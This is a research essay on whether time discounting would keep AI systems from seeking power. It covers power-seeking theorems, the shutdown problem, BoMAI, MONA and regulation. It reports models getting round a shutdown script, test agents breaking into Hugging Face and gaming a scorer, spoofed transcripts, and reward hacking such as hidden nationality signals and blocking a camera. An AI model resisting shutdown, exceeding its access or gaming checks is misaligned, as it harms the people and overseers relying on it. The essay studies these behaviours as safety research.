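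In the comments on *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization*, one reader inferred that a single power would settle space efficiently, while competitors would burn most of what they reached. That assumes the single power wants the distant galaxies. An impatient power would avoid the waste of a race but would leave nearly all of the reachable universe unused.

For distant galaxies to stay unclaimed, an impatient ruler would have to deny even a small budget to anyone more patient. A billionth of a solar swarm's output could send probes to other galaxies, so a tiny patient minority could launch them if the ruler didn't. The ruler wouldn't mind someone else taking the galaxies. At half light speed, a ship that went to Andromeda and came back to attack would return in ten million years, far too late for the ruler to care. But a ship supposedly bound for Andromeda could stop ten light-years away and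 attack within the century. Unless the ruler could be sure this wouldn't happen, it might forbid the voyage, leaving the galaxies empty.

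## How steep must discounting be to stop an AI from seeking power on Earth?

An AI system too impatient to pursue other galaxies may still want everything closer to home. If it took control of the Earth, it would be taking it from everyone who lives there. An impatient agent ignores distant stars because they take so long to reach, but on Earth the wait might be only years or weeks.

### Why so many goals call for power

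Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because some kinds of behaviour help with almost any goal. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His examples include self-protection, acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. For example, an AI that only wants to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it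 has more computers and nobody switches it off.

This argument doesn't require distant resources. Self-preservation, for example, needs only a goal that extends some way into the future. Bostrom does apply the thesis to space, and in a footnote he explains the idea behind the hop test, which is that discounting reduces the value of what a later probe uses and the value of what it gains by the same factor. But the AI that calculates pi has the same reason to acquire the computers in the next building as it has to acquire resources in space.

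In another footnote, Bostrom allows that a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it had "a very high discount rate", but he doesn't say how high the rate would have to be.

### The threshold rate

Suppose an agent can stake everything it has on a plan that takes τ years. With probability p the plan succeeds and multiplies the agent's resources by G; otherwise the agent loses everything. If value is proportional to resources, the plan is worth pG × e^(−rτ) times what the agent has now. The earlier test for a hop therefore applies, with pG in place of B/C, and the plan attracts the agent if

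r < ln(pG) ÷ τ

The same formula holds whether the agent values a stock of resources or the income from them. Valuing the income multiplies both sides of the comparison by 1/r, so the factor cancels.

An AI that has the use of $100,000 worth of computing a year would multiply its resources by about a billion if it gained control of the world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion a year. If the plan takes one year and is almost certain to succeed, the discount rate needed to deter the AI is ln(10^9), or about 20.7, which is 2,070% a year. At that rate, the value of a good halves for every 12 days of delay.

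Discounting stops an AI from seeking power only if the AI's discount rate exceeds the plan's average growth rate. A billionfold gain in a year is about 30 doublings, or one every 12 days, so the AI would decline only if it discounted future value by more than half every 12 days.

A low chance of success makes surprisingly little difference. If the chance is 1%, value still has to halve every 16 days to deter the agent, and if it is one in a million, every 37 days. The agent is much easier to deter if its plan is slower. If gaining control of the world economy takes ten years instead of one, the threshold discount rate drops to 207% a year, at which value halves every four months.

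The agent's goal can matter more than the odds, because a much lower discount rate is enough to deter an agent that gains less from extra resources. If value grows only with the square root of resources, the one-year threshold falls by half, to about 1,040%. If no amount of extra resources could more than double the value the agent gets, the threshold falls to 69%.

The next table compares the Earth with more distant prizes. The solar-system row assumes that an agent controls all the energy humanity now uses and gives it up for 31 years to build Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors. The last two rows repeat the earlier results for probes travelling at half the speed of light. Every row assumes that success is certain.

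| Prize | Resources multiplied by | Wait | Highest rate at which it pays | Value halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World economy, fast plan | 10^9 | 1 year | 2,070% | 12 days |
| World economy, slow plan | 10^9 | 10 years | 207% | 4 months |
| Solar-collector swarm | 7 × 10^12 | 31 years | 95% | 9 months |
| A neighbouring star | 10^12 (value ÷ cost of the probe) | 10 years | 276% | 3 months |
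| Andromeda | 10^24 (value ÷ cost of the probe) | 5 million years | 0.0011% | 63,000 years |

The neighbouring star has a higher threshold discount rate than the swarm because the agent risks only a probe on it, rather than everything it owns. But the estimate of the resources needed to reach the star assumes a civilisation that already has the swarm. An agent with a 200% discount rate would take the world economy and might never build the collectors that make the star so easy to reach.

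An agent with a 5% rate would want everything in the table except Andromeda. The rate would have to be about 400 times higher to make it leave the Earth alone. The thresholds for Andromeda and for the one-year plan differ by a factor of almost two million, and a rate anywhere between them would deter the agent from claiming distant galaxies but not from seeking power on Earth.

Even a discount rate above the threshold doesn't guarantee restraint, because an agent can start a plan without intending to finish it. Suppose the first week of the one-year plan would multiply the agent's resources by ten. That week would be worth carrying out at any rate up to about 12,000% a year. An agent too impatient for the whole plan would still take the first week's gain, then consider what it could gain the following week.

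A fast mind that discounts by subjective time reaches these rates more easily. At a thousand times human speed, a rate of 2% per subjective year is 2,000% per calendar year, close to the threshold for the one-year plan. But if the plan consists mostly of thinking, the faster mind also finishes it a thousand times sooner, and the two effects cancel out. The faster discounting would deter the AI only from plans that depend on slow processes, such as construction or persuading people.

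### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace the informal argument with theorems. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a state's reward for every step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor, γ. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next state, and at γ = 1 it cares about its average reward over an endless future.

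One definition of a state's power is how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. So the second agent has more power, whatever the discount factor.

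The theorems are about which choice is best for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues count reward functions by taking one and swapping which states get which rewards. If one choice leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers, then it is better or tied under at least half of these rearrangements. This holds for every discount factor, but few realistic environments have such exact symmetry.

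With no discounting (γ = 1), the requirements are much looser. Only the states or cycles in which the agent can remain forever matter, and an agent tends to end up in the larger set of them. A shutdown state is a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is best under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore best under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

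Turner and colleagues prove less for discount factors just below 1. Because their measure of power changes smoothly with γ, an action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave to later work a proof that the action also tends to be *optimal* there. They call it a conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would accumulate resources at others' expense.

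How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends partly on how long a step lasts. If a step is one minute, a factor of 0.99 makes value halve every 69 minutes, which is far steeper than any threshold in the table. Halving every 12 days requires a factor of about 0.99996.

In the same kind of model, a delay weakens the result. Suppose the agent can shut down now and receive that state's reward forever, or carry on, get nothing for a while, and then settle in the best of n states. All rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1. If rewards after the delay are weighted by w, carrying on is better for a fraction w × n/(n + 1) of reward functions. With a thousand states, that is about 90% when w is 0.9 and 10% when w is 0.1. Carrying on is better for most reward functions only if the delay is shorter than the time discounting takes to halve a reward's value.

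Discounting has a stronger effect here than in the threshold formula because these rewards have a ceiling. The agent's average reward can at most double, however many options it keeps open, whereas the formula allows a billionfold gain. Which model fits an AI better depends on whether its goal also has a ceiling.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to the method of counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there and staying. Either designers can solve the problem by adding a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide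 to what the agent will do, even when shutdown is only one state.

He also points out that an agent acts on the reward function it has. Most rearrangements of its rewards would favour survival, but we can predict what it will do from this only if training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements instead. The theorems don't include that premise. The threshold formula avoids this objection only because it assumes an agent that already wants resources.

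### Patience and the off switch

Taking over the world economy is an extreme case. An AI might also resist shutdown merely to finish what it is doing. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to manipulate the button, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more to do so.

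His example is an agent that wants to discover facts. To be of much use, it should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today. Suppose that pressing the button would end its work after today, and that it could spend today preventing this. If it works today, it discovers 50 facts and then shuts down. If it protects itself instead, it discovers none today and 101 tomorrow. Provided that an idle day before shutdown makes no difference to it, an agent with this preference will give up the 50 facts to keep running.

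The theorem assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes and that its rankings are consistent. It also covers agents that prefer to be shut down, which will give something up to get the shutdown button pressed. The theorem would not apply to an agent that never gave up anything today to get more tomorrow, but such an agent would be nearly useless.

If an agent has a constant discount rate of r per year and a steady output, its whole future is worth 1/r years of output to it, and it would give up at most that much to avoid a permanent shutdown. The table lists this amount alongside the weight the agent gives to a reward three months away, which is a rough measure of whether it would work properly on a three-month project. The last column shows the present value of what it expects to lose if it is certain to be shut down in a month.

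| Discount rate | Weight of a reward in three months | Output it would give up to avoid shutdown now | Loss from certain shutdown in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.998 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 100% | 0.78 | 1 year | 11 months |
| 2,070% (halves every 12 days) | 0.006 | 18 days | 3 days |
| 25,300% (halves every day) | about 10^−28 | 1.4 days | under a millisecond |

At the discount rate that removes the motive for the one-year takeover, the agent gives a three-month project less than 1% of its undiscounted weight, yet it would still give up 18 days of output to avoid being switched off. If blocking the shutdown took only an hour's work, the agent would resist unless the weight it gives future output halved at least every 42 minutes. An agent that impatient would be useless for an afternoon's work. Impatience can make an AI safe to switch off only if resisting always takes more work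 than its discounted future output is worth to it, and nobody can guarantee that.

In experiments, AI systems have resisted shutdown to finish very short tasks. Thorstad (2026) describes one such experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Nothing in the task depended on what happened even a week later.

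Adding an instruction to comply reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad therefore reads the results mainly as evidence of unclear instructions, and notes that the resistance did no significant harm. He seems right that the results aren't evidence of a settled wish to survive, but they do count against the idea that a short task keeps an AI from interfering with its own shutdown.

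Thorstad also questions whether an agent has to act on the preference it would have if nobody asked it anything. His dog drops something disgusting when he tells it to, although it would rather eat it. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. If engineers could make that preference reliable, it would solve the problem however little the AI discounted the future.

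### Would it take what it could use?

Thorstad's broader complaint is that the convergence thesis conflates several claims. Power may help with many goals even if not every agent pursues it, and an agent may pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an AI would care so little about such things that it would accept the catastrophe to gain power.

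He reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but doubts that disempowering people would help them do that. It would remove some options by leaving fewer independent agents to deal with. An agent can also favour plans that leave options open without trying to maximise the chance that they stay open.

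Given these criticisms, the threshold formula describes only an AI's motive. It gives the discount rate at which the gain stops being attractive, but an AI that cares about people may refuse even an attractive gain. This seriously limits the argument that AIs would seek power by default. But caring about people would restrain an impatient AI less, because it discounts the future harm it does as well as its future gains.

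Suppose a plan gives an AI ten times its present resources after a month, but causes harm ten years later that the AI considers a thousand times worse than losing everything it has now. At an annual discount rate of 1%, the harm is worth about 905 in today's terms against a gain of 10, and the AI refuses. At 100%, the harm is worth 0.05 and the gain 9.2, and the AI goes ahead. It refuses again only above about 2,760%, where it values ten times its resources in a month less than what it has now. An AI with a rate between about 48% and 2,760% would therefore be safer if it were more patient.

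Thorstad also argues that training on huge amounts of human text makes an AI less likely to grossly misunderstand a goal. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, it said no and gave sensible reasons. That is some evidence that the model understood what people want, but it doesn't show whether a system would act on that understanding during a difficult task. Better evidence on that question appeared a few weeks after his paper.

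### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines what the agents did and why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the investigation, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI over a total of six days.

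The agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, and much of their joint effort went into getting the test's scoring program to accept answers they hadn't properly earned. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 700 took part in the attack and that, by METR's reconstruction, their motive was to find out how the scorer worked. An earlier account in The Decoder said they were trying to steal the solutions.

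On either account, they appear to have wanted to do well on a test. Nobody has reported that they wanted money, lasting control over computers, or anything else that would matter after the test. They still gained unauthorized access to another company's systems.

This is unsurprising given the threshold formula. Suppose that unauthorised access raises a test score from 10% to 100% within three days. An agent that cares only about its score and expects to get away with it will want that access unless it discounts at least as fast as halving value about every 22 hours. An agent that impatient could hardly take a test lasting several days.

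The agents' motive is uncertain. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the agents' records can't be trusted without checking. The agents also may not have had anything as orderly as a discount rate. Training may have taught them habits that they followed whether or not these served a goal.

The incident also falls well short of what Thorstad asks for, since acquiring what seemed useful for one test is far from trying to disempower humanity. But a narrow, short-term aim did lead to a serious breach, and the case doesn't seem to be unique. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to investigate what "motives" lay behind the worst of them. Those motives would be among the most useful things to know for anyone hoping to rely on short-sighted goals.

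### Bargaining with an impatient AI

People might offer an AI something it wants in return for good behaviour. A patient AI that cares about resources should be easy to tempt with space, since people could promise it whole galaxies without giving up anything they need now. An impatient AI would value that promise less, though it would have to be very impatient to place much less value on resources inside the solar system.

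Suppose an AI has $100,000 worth of computing a year, and people offer it a millionth of the energy from a solar-collector swarm, starting in 50 years. If output grows in proportion to energy, that is about 7 × 10^15 times what it has now. The offer is worth more to the AI than an immediate doubling of its computing at any discount rate below 73%. Even if the AI thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that people will keep their word, the limit is 45%. At a 100% rate, the promise is worth about a millionth of what the AI already has. An offer of Andromeda, with its trillion stars, is worth less than the doubled computing at any rate above about 0.0016%.

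Immediate payments for good behaviour, by contrast, become less expensive as the AI's discount rate rises. Suppose the same AI has a 1% chance of gaining control of the world economy within a year, and will lose everything if it fails. To make it prefer good behaviour, people would have to pay it about $990 billion a year at a 1% discount rate, $368 billion at 100%, $45 million at 1,000%, and about $206,000 at 1,500%. Above roughly 1,610%, it would reject this plan even without payment. People could therefore afford to buy off a very impatient AI, but not one with a discount rate that economists would consider plausible.

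The payments would have to be ongoing. If the AI received a large sum in advance, it could spend the money and then start its plan. A steady income that stops as soon as the AI misbehaves gives it something to lose right away, provided that people notice quickly.

Threats run into the same difficulty. The worst an owner can ordinarily do to an AI that wants only to keep producing is to shut it down permanently, and an impatient AI places little value on the later output it would lose. Suppose the value it places on output halves with every 12 days of delay, and its owners take a month to discover that it has broken the rules. Even if shutdown were certain, it would lose only three days of output in today's terms, so it would break the rules for a gain worth four days. With a 1% annual discount rate, it would risk a century of output, and the same threat would deter almost anything short of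 a takeover.

Trust is a further problem for both sides. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify that it had done so, because otherwise it would miss out on good deals. An impatient AI should lose little by binding itself this way. At a 100% discount rate, everything it could do from year ten onwards is worth only 0.005% of its whole future, so it should be willing to give up control over those years in return for almost nothing.

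The buyer then has to collect what the AI promised, as in the trade in sunlight. By year ten the AI will have spent the payment, and it will have a strong reason to break its promise unless keeping it has become part of its goal.

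## Can an AI system be made short-sighted, and would it stay so?

An AI that discounted the future by more than half every 12 days would turn down a one-year plan to take over the world economy. But developers can't set that rate directly in a modern AI system. They train the system by repeatedly adjusting it towards behaviour that scores well, and any goals it has emerge from that process. Developers choose the time horizon used in training, but they have much less control over how far ahead the trained system's goals will extend.

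### The discount factor, the episode and the goal

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high totals. When the training algorithm adds up the rewards that follow an action, it multiplies each one by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay, as in the power-seeking theorems. One unit of reward per step, forever, is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), a total called the effective horizon. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.007.

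Training also usually comes in episodes, such as one game or one conversation, each starting afresh. The algorithm gives no credit for anything that happens after an episode ends, so even without discounting, a 50-step episode rewards at most 50 steps of foresight.

Neither number is the time preference of the goal the system learns. Suppose developers train a delivery robot in a simulated town that resets every midnight, and reward it for each parcel it delivers. The robot might come to want parcels delivered today, or on any day, however distant. Both goals produce the same behaviour in the simulation, where there is no tomorrow to prepare for, so they earn the same reward. In a real town, a robot with the second goal might spend today building more robots so that more parcels are delivered later.

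If the robot gave up deliveries in training to prepare for a time after the episode ended, its score would fall and the algorithm would correct the behaviour. Short episodes therefore discourage far-sighted behaviour that lowers the score, but they don't remove a far-sighted goal that leaves the training score unchanged. Behaviour can also extend well beyond the training horizon. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues point out in *MONA* (2025).

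### When a discount factor of zero isn't enough

Short-sighted training can also fail to reward only the present. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
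|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always gains half a unit now and loses a whole unit on the next step. A learner should therefore cooperate only if its discount factor, γ, is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so a properly short-sighted learner should always defect.

Simple learners almost never cooperated with their future selves. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that had cooperated tended to be doing well when they were compared, so they were copied. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although every learner still had a discount factor of zero.

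A learner could also cooperate without any such selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperation stayed at around 80–90%. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its cooperation followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and most of its defection followed defection, for a reward of −1/2. It could therefore estimate the value of cooperation to be at least as high as that of defection.

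Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy. They switched the learners between copies of the game, so that each inherited the consequences of another's last move. Cooperation then fell close to its original level in most cases, though it still reached 20% in some small populations. The remedy worked poorly in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster and further.

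These are toy experiments, and one used a learner with a single adjustable number. Ordinary commercial practice could still have a similar effect. If a company trains a chatbot on single replies but keeps whichever version has the most subscribers after three months, it is selecting for effects that last three months.

### A short-sighted agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a short horizon with a physical barrier. Their design, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximizes only the rewards in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

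BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then its rewards for the episode are final. Taking over the world therefore wouldn't raise its score, even if it could work out how. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the thesis that intelligent agents tend to seek power. The agent might still have an incentive to gain power over things inside the room, including the operator.

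BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for a whole episode when the agent expects to learn enough from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of such episodes falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but call this speculation.

This works only if BoMAI believes that outside events can't change its reward. It might suspect that its real reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, that theory fits the evidence as well as the true one. BoMAI might then try to trick the operator into arranging the tampering later.

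Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as unchanging until the door opens should need less memory than one that tracks events outside. If each extra memory cell halves a model's starting probability, a model that needs 100 more cells is about 10^30 times less likely at the start. They prove that, with a steep enough penalty, BoMAI will probably settle on harmless models and stay with them.

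The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard of learning tasks, where the successful programs that dealt with larger environments used more memory. The proof also doesn't establish how many episodes must pass before BoMAI becomes safe. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

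BoMAI also has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues don't consider this kind of deception dangerous, because operators can test an answer, learn from its failure, and use a later episode to ask for the best argument against the next proposal. That works if the failures are survivable. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to sabotage a medical treatment, but also none to mention that the treatment will kill patients in ten years.

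### Borrowing the overseer's foresight

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", aims to get useful long-term work from a system without training it to look ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

where the approval is an estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action will help later. In training, this is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The system can learn to take the first step of a long project, but only because the overseer thinks it is a good first step.

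MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through an undesirable strategy that takes at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The model was rewarded in the first step for correct tests, even if they were too easy. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

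In the second environment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the finances of an English applicant more negatively than those of a Welsh one with identical figures, and a monitor checking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the text. When the researchers switched the nationalities, the model's decisions became much less accurate. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the switch did not affect its accuracy.

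The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent could push two blocks into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode when the first block went in. Agents trained to plan further ahead learned to block the camera's view and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended.

These results show that MONA can remove an incentive that ordinary training creates. Farquhar and colleagues also prove, in a formal model of incentives, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win approval now, perhaps by misleading the overseer. They warn that MONA doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system, because a model may have picked up aims that this training neither rewards nor removes.

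Approval can bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The hidden nationality signals returned, because they helped the copy make profitable decisions. Even a prediction market could cause this problem, since traders who spotted the hidden signals would correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would reward the trick without understanding it. Approval is safest when it depends on whether the overseer can see why a step would help, not on how things turn out.

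A system trained with MONA therefore acts on its overseer's time preference. If the overseer discounts at 0.1% a year and wants probes on their way to other stars, a well-trained system should help to build them, even though its training never rewarded results more than one step away. It would also help to gather power if the overseer approved. The method limits strategies that the overseer can't understand, but still allows ambitious ones that the overseer understands and approves of.

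### What short-sightedness costs

That limit can make a system less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have trouble producing such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They present MONA as preparation for far more capable AI systems and don't recommend it for those of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could probably detect and correct.

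A developer can recover some performance by training the agent to optimize several steps ahead and using the overseer's approval to account for anything later. In the grid experiment, a longer horizon helped the agent when the overseer's judgement was poor, but it also made the camera trick more likely. Steps must also be small enough for the overseer to judge, because a single step that lets an agent write and run a whole program may be enough to carry out a complete scheme.

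Useful agents also tend to look ahead for a deeper reason. *General agents contain world models* (2025) finds that an agent able to achieve goals with many steps must have learned how its environment responds to its actions, and shows how to recover that knowledge from its choices. For goals n steps deep, the error in the recovered knowledge shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so it halves when an agent can handle goals four times as deep. An agent that optimises only the next step doesn't need this knowledge, but it may have it anyway, for example from reading large amounts of text.

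A person or another system can do the long-term planning instead. If people do it, their planning ability limits the project. If a more capable AI does it, the developer again has to worry about a far-sighted AI.

### Goals that expire

A designer could instead write an end date into the goal. Suppose a robot sorts letters for an eight-hour shift and earns up to one point a minute, or 480 points in all. If it is still running at the end of the shift, it loses 48,000 points. A 1% chance of running late therefore lowers its expected score by 480 points, as much as it could earn in the whole shift. If the robot has a sure way to shut down on time, its best plan must have at least a 99% chance of doing so. A larger penalty moves that minimum closer to 100%.

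This goal is consistent over time because its rewards depend on fixed dates, as in the schedules Lattimore and Hutter studied. The robot also has no reason to tamper with its clock, since running late would be a disaster by its present standards. And the robot can't prevent the end of the shift or bring it forward, whereas it could do either with the press of a shutdown button.

An AI system with an expiring goal might still resist anyone who tried to switch it off early. If it could spend the first hour making that impossible, it would give up 60 of its 480 points. That would be worthwhile if it thought the chance of otherwise being switched off at the start was more than one in eight. An expiring goal removes the incentive for plans that produce benefits only after the deadline, such as a year-long takeover, but not for quick ones.

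The penalty can itself cause problems if the robot can't be certain that it will shut down. A one-in-a-million chance of failure lowers its expected score by 0.048 points, about what it earns in three seconds of sorting, so it wouldn't stop sorting for long to reduce that risk. But if it ran out of letters by noon, reducing the risk would be the only way left to raise its expected score. It might spend the afternoon building a machine to keep itself switched off, and that machine would keep running after the robot had shut down.

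### Successors and buyers

The robot might also build a helper to sort letters faster. If giving the helper an end date took even a second longer, the robot would omit the date, because its goal gives no weight to what the helper does tomorrow. A designer can forbid helpers that outlast the shift, but safety then depends on that rule covering every way the robot could leave something behind. The robot's short-sightedness gives it no reason to respect the rule's purpose.

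Far-sighted agents could also trade with the robot to get it to serve their ends. In the sunlight trade, an impatient owner sold later output to a patient buyer. An agent whose goal ends tonight would likewise trade its influence over tomorrow for help with one extra letter today. Many short-lived agents could make such trades, and together they might carry out a plan that none of them cared about.

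A short-sighted AI system is hard to keep short-sighted. A patient agent has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version with different aims would be less useful to it. A short-sighted agent lacks that reason, since it loses nothing if someone makes its next version far-sighted. Developers who want longer projects done would have a reason to make that change, so any lasting restraint has to come from people.

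### Restricting long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose to make that restraint law. Cohen also designed BoMAI, and his co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents have an incentive to deceive people and escape control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable agents. (An agent that gains by deceiving people can also gain by passing their tests.) They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them and make reporting mandatory.

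A legal limit on long-term planning would apply to competitors too, whereas a company that gave it up on its own might lose customers to one that didn't. But regulators would need to decide what counts as long-term. An agent with a one-month horizon is safe from this danger only if no plan could give it control within a month, and the safe horizon gets shorter as AI systems become able to work faster.

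Regulators would also need to know which systems break the rule. They could read the discount factor and episode length in a developer's training code, but Krueger's cooperating learners would have passed that inspection. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, proposes basing rules on the sequences of actions that agents carry out autonomously, which are easier to observe than goals. Neither approach would reliably catch a system that does serious harm within a short task, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

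### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure language models' time preferences by asking them to make choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models either $1,000 now or a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model would find as attractive as $1,000 now. If that sum is $2,000, money after that delay has half the weight of money now.

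They then compared the weights with exponential and hyperbolic curves. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve and fitted an exponential one poorly. Across the models tested, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse as model size increased. The analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

*Utility Engineering* concludes that larger models place considerable weight on the future. This fairly describes their answers about the next five years, but those answers are little evidence of how they would value resources in the distant future. A hyperbolic discounter with k at 10% a year and an exponential discounter with a rate of 8.1% assign weights that differ by no more than about 0.02 during the first five years. At 1,000 years, the first gives a weight of about 0.01 and the second about 10^−35. A hyperbolic curve would make the farthest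 galaxies the most important if it continued over cosmic time, but an experiment that only covers delays of up to five years cannot show that it does.

Other studies found less consistent results. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven language models with people in 53 countries and found that the models clustered at the patient end of the range. Several GPT models and DeepSeek gave answers that implied they would rather receive the same money later, which the paper says makes no economic sense. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not adjust their willingness to wait in the expected way when the delay and the extra money changed.

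Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire to measure models' discount rates. People's hyperbolic rate on this questionnaire is about 0.013 a day, which means money loses half its value when delayed by about 77 days. The models' rates were below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. Taken at face value, that is far longer than the 12 days needed to deter a one-year takeover. But the answers were unstable. Reasoning step by step made one small model more impatient and a slightly larger one more patient.

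The same researchers tested whether models could choose sensibly when given a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes said that only results within one to five years mattered. That made the ten-year option useless, but Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose it about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones, including Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

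A language model can look impatient without discounting the future, just as it can look patient without understanding a delay. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate the possible causes with a statistical model that includes a discount factor but also allows for choices in which the language model looks only one step ahead, repeats its previous action, or picks at random. Without those allowances, a language model that values later results but often fails to consider them would appear to have a high discount rate. Better planning could make such a model far-sighted without any change in its goal.

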